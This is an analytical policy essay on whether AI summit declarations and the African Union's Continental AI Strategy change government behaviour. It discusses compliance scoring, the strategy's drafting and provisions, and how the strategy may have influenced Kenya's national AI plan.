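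The Australian Government said that the declaration complements its "existing work" on responsible AI. Governments like to say this because it reassures people at home that their government has agreed to nothing awkward, but it is also close to an admission that the endorsement required nothing new.

Kenya is the strongest case for endorsement having an effect. It had no significant AI testing programme in 2023, and the summits allowed its officials to be present while a network was forming. Their participation does not show whether much testing has followed in Kenya.

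China endorsed Bletchley but not Seoul, which makes it a comparison that most accounts of the summits lack. If the Seoul texts had changed behaviour, the governments that endorsed them should have moved ahead of China on severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives little sign that they did. In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. The September 2025 version of China's non-binding safety framework made "prevent loss of control" a governance principle. Zhang and colleagues caution that China's rules are still aimed mainly at content and security and that its preparations for catastrophic risk are underdeveloped, but the same was true of many Seoul endorsers.

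Laws are harder to trace to a declaration than institutes are. A statute that cites Bletchley in its preamble would show that its drafters knew the text, but they might have written the same statute without it. Similar content doesn't prove influence either. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for similar frameworks. All three resemble what companies promised at Seoul in May 2024. Velasco and colleagues list the EU code among the initiatives that built on the summits' commitments.

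The two American states had not endorsed anything, however, and the federal government, which had signed the ministers' statement, passed no such law. Anthropic had also published a policy of this kind in September 2023, before the first summit. If ideas from Seoul influenced state law, they probably did so through the companies' practice and the people who study it, and the federal government's signature seems to have had little to do with it.

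### How researchers score summit promises

Nobody appears to have systematically scored how well governments keep their AI summit promises. The closest model is the work of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep the promises they make at G7 summits.

For its latest report, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, selected 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Canada. Analysts used public documents and news reports to judge what each of the eight members, including the EU, did between the day after the summit and 1 June 2026. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The group then converts the average *s* into a percentage:

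$$\text{percentage} = \frac{s + 1}{2} \times 100$$

The overall average was +0.61, or 80%. Two of the 20 commitments were about AI, and both scored 88%. One was to support AI in small and medium-sized firms. Six members got +1 for it, while Japan and the United States got 0, so the average was +0.75. Neither commitment concerned the safety of frontier models. Hazra and Bisagni (2024), in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, found a higher average, 96%, for the 2023 summit, and they did not score a promise on AI safety either.

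These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A government that has only started work on a commitment scores 0, which converts to 50%. The group scores only the commitments it selects as priorities, so the average does not describe all 148. Above all, the method has no comparison group and does not account for governments' earlier plans. For example, the commitment on small firms was to "sustain investments" in AI adoption programmes, so a government could earn full marks by leaving its budget unchanged.

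Applying the same scale to Bletchley would probably produce very generous scores, because almost any AI policy would count as "appropriate". The scale would work better on the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, because a scorer could look for a proposal dated before February 2025.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter design to companies. The researchers used the wording of eight promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored 16 companies on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The researchers relied only on what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did. They also recommended that companies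 report whether they had changed their behaviour because of the promises, which the G7 scores don't measure.

The companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil-society tracker that found six firms had fully complied, four had partly done so and six had fallen short.

Researchers could score governments in much the same way. For the Paris Declaration, they might check whether a country has a confidential channel that accepts reports about AI from people outside the company concerned, and whether its published evaluations use the common format. A small team could score nine governments in a few weeks.

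### The complaint that declarations lack teeth

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting. CeSIA had made a similar criticism of French summitry before. Its article *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* said that President Macron had promised acceleration at the February 2025 summit without any significant progress on coordinating risks internationally. The article also reports broad public support in France for international red lines, mandatory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers and mandatory incident reporting. These are roughly the measures an enforceable declaration would contain, but the Paris signatories agreed to little of this in binding form.

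Defenders of the summits would answer that non-binding texts can achieve things that treaties can't, or can't achieve soon. The interim International AI Safety Report came out six months after the Bletchley summit, and the international network of AI safety institutes met after a year. The Council of Europe's AI treaty was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. Non-binding texts also attract governments that would never accept a binding one, and both the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

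Some of the institutions have outlasted the politics that produced them, which may be the best argument that endorsement changes what governments do. The Trump administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety and declined to sign the Paris Statement, yet its officials hosted the network in San Diego ten months later. To continue, the network had to adopt a new name and a narrower, more technical purpose.

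Velasco and colleagues go further. They argue that the regular rhythm of summits keeps governments and companies accountable, and that attention from heads of government strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. This is plausible, but they drew on a workshop with people who had organised earlier summits, and they did not compare companies or governments with any that had stayed away. They were also writing before the Paris summit, where the Seoul ministers' thresholds failed to appear. (One of the memo's main authors, Charles Martinet, was affiliated with CeSIA, so sympathy for summits and impatience with their results evidently go together.)

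I think the disagreement depends on how much a government or institute must give up to keep a promise. Downs and colleagues argued that the further an agreement pushes states from what they would do anyway, the more enforcement it needs, because the temptation to cheat grows too. An institute gives up little by sharing its test methods, and it gets other institutes' methods in return, so a voluntary network is enough. But when a government insists that a developer delay a profitable model because it failed a safety test, the developer loses money, a competitor gains customers, and the government may be accused of handing the lead to another country. CeSIA's complaint is hard to answer for promises of that sort, which matter most if the risks are as serious as the declarations suggest.

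Even without penalties, declarations could achieve a good deal more if someone checked whether signatories kept their promises. The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host starts again with its own staff and priorities, and a promise made to the last host can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a standing secretariat that would carry work from one summit to the next and follow up with companies on their commitments. Velasco and colleagues prefer a small core team that stays on while hosts change, with meetings between summits to track progress.

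Monitoring could start with questions that can be answered without confidential information, such as whether the developer of a new frontier model notified the authorities in the countries concerned and gave outside assessors its risk assessments and enough access to test the model. A secretariat of five people could ask these questions after every major release and publish the answers, including any refusals to respond.

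## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

Unlike the AI summits, the African Union has a permanent secretariat and a date for reviewing its own progress. Its Continental AI Strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and divides the work among the Union's Commission, member governments, companies and donors. The Union's main request to its 55 member states is that each write and carry out its own AI strategy.

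### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The project began in 2019, when African ministers for communications and information technology met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and requested a working group on AI to study, among other things, a common African position. According to *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025), the group, chaired by Egypt, first met in February 2021, and little more emerged until May 2022. By then the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and an expert panel were reportedly drafting a strategy, but it was unclear whether this was the same project or a second one.

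Work on the strategy sped up in November 2023, when the ministers approved a conceptual framework. The Executive Council endorsed it in early 2024 and told the Commission to move faster. From 19 to 24 April 2024, the Commission held open online consultations on AI's benefits, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation. The African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024) allots half an hour per theme to a panel and an hour to questions and comments. Written comments were due on 25 April. A full draft was ready in May, so the drafters had either written most of it before the public commented or worked very fast.

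Officials then circulated the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) for validation, the stage at which governments and experts check a text before ministers consider it. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had given technical and financial support. The final text clearly shows its influence, recommending several UNESCO tools and training courses.

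The Union made two important changes to the draft in the final version. It added a fifteenth action area, on information integrity and media literacy, and it put a "call for action" in the summary, with separate tasks for the Commission, member states, companies and donors. Without that list, a government would have had to search about 60 pages to find out what the Union wanted it to do.

The ministers endorsed the strategy in June 2024, according to We Are Tech Africa's *AU to Evaluate AI Strategy and Digital Compact in Accra* (2024). The Executive Council then endorsed it at its meeting in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July.

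The African Union had reason to hurry because UN members were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the Commission, told the Council in Accra that the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those talks. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the main aim was to influence the UN, not to govern AI in Africa. Their conclusion explains the timing well but seems too strong as a description of the strategy, since most of the planned actions concern African schools, farms, laws and computing, and the timetable runs for six years after the UN talks ended.

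### What the Council's endorsement requires

The endorsement creates almost no legal duty. As Yilma and Wodajo report, the Council "requested" three things of member states:

1. Support the implementation of the strategy and the African Digital Compact.
2. Ask their diplomats at the UN to argue for the Compact's main recommendations.
3. Take an active part in global talks on AI governance and promote the strategy there.

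Two of the three concern diplomacy. Only the first requires anything at home, and "support" could mean a new law or a speech.

The Council could have made the strategy binding. Under its rules of procedure, it can issue regulations, which apply in all member states, and directives, which bind states to an objective but let them choose the means. Its recommendations, declarations and opinions are only guidance. A decision that endorses a plan and requests support for it looks much more like a recommendation than a directive. The Union's founding treaty lets the heads of state impose sanctions, such as cutting transport links, on members that ignore the Union's decisions and policies, but they seem very unlikely to sanction a country for having no AI strategy.

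A strategy can still lead to law. Yilma and Wodajo point out that the European Commission hinted at legislation in its AI plan of December 2018, and the EU AI Act followed in 2024. But the African Union has no parliament that can pass laws for the whole continent. It has usually relied on treaties for detailed rules that bind states, and these can be slow, as its experience with data protection shows.

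### A treaty, a framework and a strategy

Heads of state adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cyber security and personal data protection, in Equatorial Guinea in June 2014. It needed 15 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 8 June 2023. States that have ratified it must have a data protection law and an independent authority to enforce that law. They must also protect people from decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data. The treaty therefore already covers some uses of AI. For example, a benefits office could break this rule if it let an AI model reject claims with no human involvement.

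The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Data Policy Framework in February 2022, and the Union published it that July. The framework is meant to strengthen and harmonise how African countries govern data and to create a shared data space. Governments could start using it immediately, but they are not required to.

| | Malabo Convention | Data Policy Framework | Continental AI Strategy |
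|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Treaty | Non-binding framework | Non-binding strategy |
| Approved by | Heads of state, June 2014 | Executive Council, February 2022 | Executive Council, July 2024 |
| Must each state ratify? | Yes | No | No |
| Start | In force from 8 June 2023 | Usable on endorsement | First phase from 2025 |
| If a government ignores it | A state that has ratified breaks international law | No legal breach | No legal breach |

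Like the Data Policy Framework, the AI strategy is a policy document rather than a treaty. If the Union had adopted an AI treaty in Accra, and it took as long as the Malabo Convention to enter into force, it would do so in 2033, three years after the strategy ends.

Many African governments have also passed laws without waiting for the Malabo Convention to take effect. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, count 36 African countries with data protection laws, more than twice the number of ratifications the convention needed. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect such laws to play a key role in regulating AI. The Union agrees and wants governments to start by enforcing and amending their existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer rights, competition and whistleblowing. Work on a whistleblowing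 law would help Sierra Leone follow the strategy and keep the promise it made in Paris.

### Focus areas and timetable

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists five focus areas in its summary and six in its main text. The additional area is governance, which the summary treats as part of dealing with risk. The strategy's 15 action areas fit the list of six better.

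| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | AI governance and regulation, regional and national |
| Benefits | AI in the public sector; in priority sectors such as farming, health and education; in private firms; support for start-ups |
| Capabilities | Data and computing; information integrity and media literacy; skills; research |
| Risks | Ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
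| Investment | Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | Cooperation within Africa; a larger part in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions |

The strategy has 15 action areas. One is explicitly about safety and four are about spreading the use of AI, which is a fair indication of the Union's priorities.

In the first phase, from 2025 to 2026, the Union and its members are to start work in every area, write national strategies, set up governance bodies, raise money and train staff. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, which covers the core projects, starts in 2028. The OECD's short summary, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gives the overall period and the review but not the start of the second phase, so a reader could easily assume that it begins in 2027.

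### Who has to do what

The Commission has the longest list of tasks. It is to write a five-year implementation plan that accounts for differences between member states, commission African-led research on AI's risks, and organise policy discussions. It is also to make AI part of the Union's development agenda and partnerships, find funding, and compile an inventory of African research centres. On security, it is to host a yearly conference on AI safety and security and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security.

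The strategy gives the regional economic communities no separate list of tasks, although officials from five of them, including ECOWAS, contributed to the text. Their tasks, which are scattered through the document, are to help governments find gaps in regulation, encourage investment in their regions, and join a coordination group on global talks. This looks like a missed opportunity, because ECOWAS has had a binding act on data protection since 2010 and so has more experience than the Union of making common digital rules that its members must follow.

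The Union asks donors, whom it calls development partners, to support uses of AI in fields such as agriculture, health and education, and to help member states build up data, computing power, skills and research. It wants most investment to come from African governments and companies, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". It also plans two forums on financing responsible AI and a regional fund that would combine development, private and philanthropic money. The strategy has no budget, so nobody can work out how much each group would have to pay.

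The call for action puts five requests to each national government:

1. Develop a national AI strategy and governance mechanisms that build the capabilities to address AI's risks and make the most of its benefits.
2. Build a national pool of AI specialists and adopt policies to attract and keep them.
3. Declare AI a national priority and raise money at home, partly through partnerships with companies.
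4. Promote AI start-ups and invest in young people's digital skills.
5. Develop regulatory instruments to address the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems".

The first request is the easiest to check, and its approximate deadline is the end of 2026, when the first phase ends. The fifth is the closest the Union comes to asking for rules on frontier AI, but it doesn't define an advanced system or specify what the rules should contain.

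The main text adds many more actions, and it is often unclear who should take them. Some are for governments, such as consulting the public when they write their strategies. The action to "Support Member States" in setting up independent oversight bodies is presumably for the Commission, but only the member states can create the bodies. The text also calls for public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, any incidents, and how to complain. It doesn't assign this task to anyone, so if a country has no register in 2030, its government and the Commission could each blame the other.

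Sierra Leone could do most of what the Union asks by publishing a strategy after a public consultation, declaring AI a priority in its development plan, funding some university places and start-up grants, and issuing guidelines on advanced systems. It would not have to pass an AI law, test a model or spend any particular amount.

The strategy has better arrangements for checking progress than the summit declarations do. The Union plans an index of each country's readiness for AI, a public dashboard and the 2027 review. But governments would evaluate their own progress, and the Union has set no penalty for failing to report.

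### How the strategy treats safety

The African Union sorts the risks of AI into four categories:

- environmental risks, from the energy and water that AI uses and the electronic waste it leaves
- system-level risks, meaning bias, discrimination and loss of privacy
- structural risks, such as job losses, wider gender gaps, unequal access to AI and disputes over intellectual property
- risks to African values, including disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge

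The Continental AI Strategy does not cover loss of control over AI or the use of AI to help make biological or chemical weapons. Both were central to the Seoul ministers' account of frontier risk two months earlier.

The Union's four categories mostly describe what AI might damage. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 sorts risks mainly by how the harm comes about: malicious use, malfunction, or wider effects on society. A faked recording of a candidate falls under threats to African values in the Union's scheme and under malicious use in the Report's. The Report's scheme is more useful to someone designing a safeguard, because a deliberate forgery and an honest error need different remedies. African researchers have used both schemes. Segun and colleagues follow the Report, while the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation where several of them work, uses the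 Union's categories in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*.

A separate part of the strategy covers safety and security, but defines them largely as cyber security. Under this definition, a system is safe and secure if intruders cannot enter it, it leaks no data, and its operators quickly find and contain any breach. A model that deceived its operators without outside interference could therefore count as safe.

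The same part lists threats to the digital sphere, to political systems, and to physical safety as generative AI becomes part of infrastructure and weapons. The list comes from a background paper that the British government prepared for the Bletchley summit. The strategy does not mention the Bletchley Declaration itself, although Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had endorsed it.

The Continental AI Strategy's most distinctive passage describes how AI systems could wrongly predict a conflict and help to start it. One state's system could forecast an attack, prompting the state to put its forces on alert, and its neighbour's system could then classify the alert as a threat. The strategy mentions existential risk only as a subject of global debates in which the Commission should lead Africa's participation.

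Besides the expert group and the conference, the planned safety measures include stronger national cyber security, common technical standards, and a centre of excellence to study risks to digital networks, political institutions and critical infrastructure. The boldest proposal, in the governance section, is an independent regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential impact on African societies. If the board could reject applications, it would resemble a licensing authority for advanced AI, but the Union has not proposed giving it that power. Developers in California, for example, would not have to apply.

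The yearly conference is a more modest proposal that would bring together governments, international organisations and companies to train people, exchange experience and discuss solutions. The strategy sets no date for the first one and does not require participants to agree on or publish anything. The conference would be more useful if governments had to report there on their regulations for advanced systems.

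### Concrete proposals or hype?

In September 2024 the ILINA Program, a Nairobi research programme on AI risks, published an article on the strategy with "Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype?" in its title.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* comes closest to a reply to the ILINA article, but does not rebut it. Segun and colleagues welcome the strategy as a big step forward, but cite the article to support their own criticism that the strategy puts limited emphasis on technical safety measures, such as reliable systems for detecting misinformation. They think the strategy's success depends on whether member states are willing and able to turn its principles into enforceable rules. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, similarly finds that the safety and transparency provisions lack detail on implementation.

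The strategy is frank about Africa's shortage of data centres, computing power and trained staff, so calling it "hype" is too harsh. Its safety proposals specify which bodies should exist but are vague about what they should do. Anyone can check whether the Commission has held a conference or designated a safety centre, but it could do both, and appoint the expert group, without anyone in Africa testing a model.

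To fill part of this gap, Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute that would test locally developed models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. They also recommend an early warning system for AI-generated disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. A model that detects a forged speech in English may miss one in Oromo, and the strategy includes no test for this.

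### The first phase so far

By mid-2025 the Union had appointed an advisory group on AI and its impact on peace, security and governance, according to Segun and colleagues. The group is the clearest result on safety as the first phase ends.

It is less clear whether the promised implementation plan has been produced. AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa 2025-2030*, published in February 2025, covers the right years but probably does not count as that plan. The Commission was supposed to write the plan, and Yilma and Wodajo describe the roadmap as a complementary resource with only high-level recommendations on governance.

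The Union and its partners have certainly held meetings, which are part of the first phase. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, brought 20 member states together with the Union in Cairo in November 2024 to discuss how to carry out the strategy. People from more than 40 African countries attended a policy dialogue during a technology fair in Ethiopia in 2025, as PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* records. (PIDA is the Union's infrastructure programme.)

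Funding and new institutions have mostly been announced rather than established, and some of the announcements came from outside the strategy. The Africa Declaration of 2025 announced a $60 billion AI fund and an Africa AI Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Union and almost every member state signed it, but the announcement did not itself give ministries money to spend. The declaration also proposed a scientific panel, whose work could easily overlap with that of the AI advisory board the Union had already planned. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, reviewed 99 African Union documents and found a wider pattern of non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI.

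Two of the safety promises were still unmet in 2025. Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country had a dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. They also recommended a yearly forum on AI safety and security at African Union level, which suggests that the conference promised in 2024 had not yet started. The Commission may have fulfilled these promises since then. According to the OECD, the readiness index was still being planned in May 2026. If it isn't ready for the 2027 review, the reviewers will have to rely mainly on governments' own reports about themselves.

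The Commission could never have completed the largest task of the first phase, which was writing the national strategies. *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that regional frameworks such as this one need the support of national commitments and strong state institutions.

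## How the African Union strategy enters national plans

Only member states can make the African Union's AI strategy national policy, and the Union gives them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for doing so, mainly by writing and carrying out their own national AI strategies. Akana and King'ori expected in 2024 that the Union's strategy would be a "guiding light" for countries doing this. Many national plans resemble the Union's strategy, but it is much harder to show that the strategy caused the resemblance. In Kenya, where there is most evidence, it seems to have supplied references and perhaps some vocabulary, but little of the national plan's structure.

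### Domestication, alignment and coincidence

Domestication is something a government does with a regional text, whereas alignment is only a match in content. A plan can therefore align with the continental strategy even if its drafters never read it. In that case the strategy did not cause the match, but something else may have. In an example from the sociologist Max Weber, people in a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain because they are responding to the rain, not copying one another.

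African governments had many shared reasons to write about AI before 2024. UNESCO surveyed 32 of them in 2021, and AI was already a priority in the national development plans of 21, according to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). When the African Union asked its members in 2024 to declare AI a national priority, many had in effect already done so. Yilma and Wodajo find that continental and national policies both emphasise AI's potential to address Africa's long-standing social and economic problems, a hope governments could hold without a regional strategy.

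The timing of the national plans doesn't show whether the African Union's strategy prompted them either. The Union counted six African countries with stand-alone AI strategies in mid-2024. By the following spring Kenya's was the sixteenth, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The two counts probably use different definitions, since 13 governments had already told UNESCO in 2021 that they had an AI strategy, so the increase after the Union adopted its strategy in July 2024 may be smaller than it looks. Governments elsewhere were also writing AI strategies, 67 between 2017 and 2023 by the Union's own count. The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape* lists five national documents from 2024, by Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia, and at least Nigeria had started work in 2023.

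### Channels from the Union to a ministry

The African Union strategy enters national plans most visibly when they cite it. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* reports that Zambia's strategy commits the country to the continental strategy, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the OECD's AI principles. All three favour ethical AI, so the citations don't show which of them, if any, made a difference. CNTI's *Sub-Saharan Africa*, a policy review by a research centre on news and technology, describes the plans of Ethiopia and Lesotho as aligned with the Union's. It says Nigeria and Zambia also drew on UNESCO, the OECD and the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk.

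A ministry can also borrow a structure. Officials who have never written an AI strategy need a list of headings, and the quickest way to get one is to look at somebody else's. Kenya built its plan from "pillars" resting on "enablers". Egypt had used the same arrangement in its 2021 strategy, and the Kenyan drafters described it in their review of other countries' plans. The Union groups its actions into focus areas instead. If Kenya borrowed its layout from another African text, the likelier source is Egypt's. (Consultants everywhere are fond of pillars and enablers, so it may have borrowed from neither.)

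Shared advisers and donors are harder to trace, and probably matter more:

- UNESCO helped the Union to write its strategy. It also has a method for assessing whether a country is ready for AI, and Kenya included the results of its own assessment in its plan. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) offers governments a similar assessment.
- GIZ, Germany's development agency, runs a programme that advises African governments on AI policy. Kenya's strategy had financial support from the European Union and the German development ministry, which GIZ managed, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*.
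- Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, had published an AI blueprint for the continent before the Union did. One of its staff contributed to the Union's text.
- Canada's International Development Research Centre helps to fund the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the Union wants to use in carrying out its strategy. Kenya thanked the same Canadian centre for supporting its plan.

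An adviser who works on both the African Union strategy and a national plan can put the same idea into each, and the texts will match even if neither group of drafters read the other's work. Data can spread in the same way. Both the Union and Kenya used CIPIT's figures on AI projects in Africa. The centre also published a guide for governments, *Informed Approach to the Design and Formulation of Artificial Intelligence National Strategy* (2024), two months after the Union adopted its strategy.

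Officials also pick up ideas from each other at workshops. The Union plans workshops on writing and carrying out a national strategy, as well as an online platform for exchanging knowledge. Other organisations also bring officials together. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* draws on a meeting in Nairobi of senior officials from 12 African countries, which the OECD organised with the French development agency and the British foreign ministry. An official might return from such a meeting with an idea from the continental strategy, the OECD or another official, and the resulting plan would rarely record the source.

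Drafts also circulate informally. In May 2024, KICTANet, a Kenyan digital policy network, posted the version that the African Union (2024) had sent out for checking. People in Kenya could have read it eight months before the country released its own draft.

Finally, funding can depend on having a national AI strategy. The Union intends to raise money partly to help members carry out their strategies, and a country without one would have nothing for that money to support. However, the Union has not made a strategy a formal condition of funding, and so far it has had little money to offer. A donor that already pays for a country's digital programmes has much more influence over that country's decisions.

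### Why governments adopt similar policies

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another "diffusion". *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, 2008), a study of anti-smoking rules in American cities, distinguishes four ways this happens: learning, imitation, competition and coercion. In Africa, coercion is easier to recognise as pressure.

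A government learns from another when it adopts a policy because the policy worked there. By early 2025, few African AI strategies had run long enough to show results, so governments had little to learn from in this sense. Kenya's drafters reviewed the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, but mainly reported what those governments hoped to achieve.

Imitation means copying a government because it is respected or because everyone else seems to be doing the same. Shipan and Volden studied cities that banned smoking in restaurants and found that the effect of imitation faded quickly, while that of learning lasted longer. A strategy that a ministry writes mainly because its neighbours have one may also be forgotten sooner, although city smoking bans are very different from a ministry's plans for data centres.

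Kenya wants to be Africa's leading AI hub, Rwanda's policy aims to make the country "Africa's Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence", and Zambia hopes to attract AI ventures for emerging economies. These countries are competing for some of the same investors, which is enough to explain why their plans make similar promises. The competition also makes it harder for the African Union to persuade them to share computing power and researchers.

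The African Union can hardly pressure members to follow its strategy, because it has little means of penalizing those that refuse. It has never threatened a member over AI and does not control much money. Donors could penalize refusal, but helping with drafting is a softer kind of influence. The evidence from Kenya shows that donors paid for the work, but not that they dictated any of it.

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, objected in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) to accounts that make the receiving government look passive, as all four mechanisms can. He argued that local actors adapt outside ideas to their own beliefs and practices, drop the parts that do not fit, and often use the rest to strengthen institutions they already have. He called this localisation. Southeast Asian governments, for example, turned a European idea of common security into the kind of informal consultation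 that ASEAN already practised. They resisted humanitarian intervention because it conflicted with their rule against interfering in each other's affairs.

If Acharya is right, African ministries will take from the continental strategy whatever helps programmes they already run. A ministry with a half-funded data centre, for example, would draw on the passages about computing power. His account also implies that the strategy's influence will be harder to detect, because an idea that a government has adapted thoroughly will look homegrown.

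### A three-part test

Three questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the regional text come first?
2. Does the national text cite it?
3. Does the national text contain something that it would otherwise lack?

If the answer to the first question is no, the regional text could not have influenced the national plan. The date to use, however, is when the national drafters could first have read the regional text. For the continental strategy, this was May 2024 at the latest, when the draft was circulating, rather than July, when the Executive Council endorsed it. Ministers had also approved an outline of its main elements in November 2023.

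Citations are weak evidence of whether the African Union strategy shaped a national plan. A citation shows that someone knew the strategy existed, but officials often add citations at the end to please a partner or make the plan look well researched. A missing citation proves little, since people also use texts without acknowledging them.

The third question, what would have happened without the regional text, therefore matters most. To answer it, a researcher should look for something unusual in the national plan, such as the public register of AI systems that the Union proposed. A chapter on skills doesn't help, because practically every AI strategy has one. Late changes to the regional text are also useful. The Union added an area called information integrity and media literacy after its May draft, so a national plan with an area of that name probably took it from the final version. Researchers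 can also compare two drafts of one national plan, from before and after the regional text appeared. The best evidence would be a minute or an email in which an official explains that the ministry added a passage because of the Union.

If a plan passes all three parts, the Union probably influenced it. Passing only the first two shows that the drafters knew of the strategy, and most claims of alignment have no stronger evidence than that.

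### Strategies older than the Union's

Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018, Egypt in 2021, and Benin, Rwanda and Senegal in 2023. All five strategies predate the continental one, so they fail the first part of the test and don't count as successes for the Union, however well their contents match.

National strategies may well have influenced the African Union's strategy, rather than the other way round. They came first, and the Union's strategy cites them, with a paragraph on each in an annex. It also recommends that members still writing a strategy draw on the experience of those that have finished. Egypt had another opportunity to influence the Union's strategy because it chaired the Union's working group on AI.

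The early national strategies, Egypt's most of all, probably influenced the African Union's. Egypt's four pillars are AI in government, AI for development, capacity-building and international relations, and each has a counterpart in the Union's strategy. These similar headings do not prove influence, because any regional organisation would probably have covered the same subjects.

The Union can still influence the early countries when they revise their strategies. Algeria, the sixth country in the annex, was already reviewing its 2021 strategy when the Union finished its own. Egypt published a second strategy in January 2025, covering the years to 2030. These revisions are promising cases for research because the continental strategy is a possible explanation for anything a new version adds.

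### Kenya's plan compared with the Union's

Kenya passes the first part of the test. The public draft of the *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025–2030* (Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, 2025) dates from January 2025, and the final version from March. But a government task force had already reported on blockchain and AI in 2019, and the country's digital master plan for 2022 to 2032 called for a national AI strategy, so Kenya would almost certainly have written one without the African Union.

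Kenya's national AI strategy refers to the African Union's continental strategy several times. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*, a law firm's commentary, notes the explicit reference. In its account of Kenya's plan, the International Science Council (2026) lists the African Union's strategy and the AI policies of the European Union and the United States as best practices.

One of Kenya's references to the continental strategy may describe a different document. It calls the strategy a blueprint for regulation, with industry codes of conduct, certification bodies and official approval of AI applications before use. In March 2024, *MIT Technology Review* described a policy draft from the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, in very similar terms. If Kenya's drafters confused the two, the citation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were partly citing a strategy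 they had not read closely.

For the third part, it helps to go through the Union's six focus areas one by one and find where Kenya deals with each.

| African Union focus area | Place in Kenya's plan | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | An enabler of its own | The Union wants rules at regional and national level, while Kenya plans a national AI policy and flexible national law |
| Benefits | No theme of its own | Kenya names farming, health and education among its aims, and covers the market for Kenyan AI products under research |
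| Capabilities | Three pillars (infrastructure, data, research) and one enabler (talent) | One area for the Union becomes four of Kenya's seven themes, with three data centres and a chip factory planned within five years |
| Risks | An enabler on ethics, equity and inclusion | Kenya puts risk frameworks under governance and cyber security under infrastructure |
| Investment | An enabler of its own | The Union plans a regional fund, while Kenya wants investors to choose Kenya |
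| Cooperation | No theme of its own | Kenya scatters partnerships across other themes, often to bring technology and skills into the country |

Kenya's plan touches on all six areas of the continental strategy, but its emphasis is quite different. Most of its headings are about building things, and its vision is to lead the region in AI research, innovation and commercialisation. Cooperation, the area in which the Union itself has most to do, has no theme of its own in the Kenyan plan, which suggests that Kenya did not start from the continental strategy.

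Kenya's themes and sub-themes do not include information integrity and media literacy, which the African Union added late to its strategy. The closest matches are a sub-theme on public AI literacy and a project to work with global technology companies against misinformation. Kenya would have had reasons for both without the Union's strategy, since the government was worried about deepfakes and the people it consulted raised misinformation.

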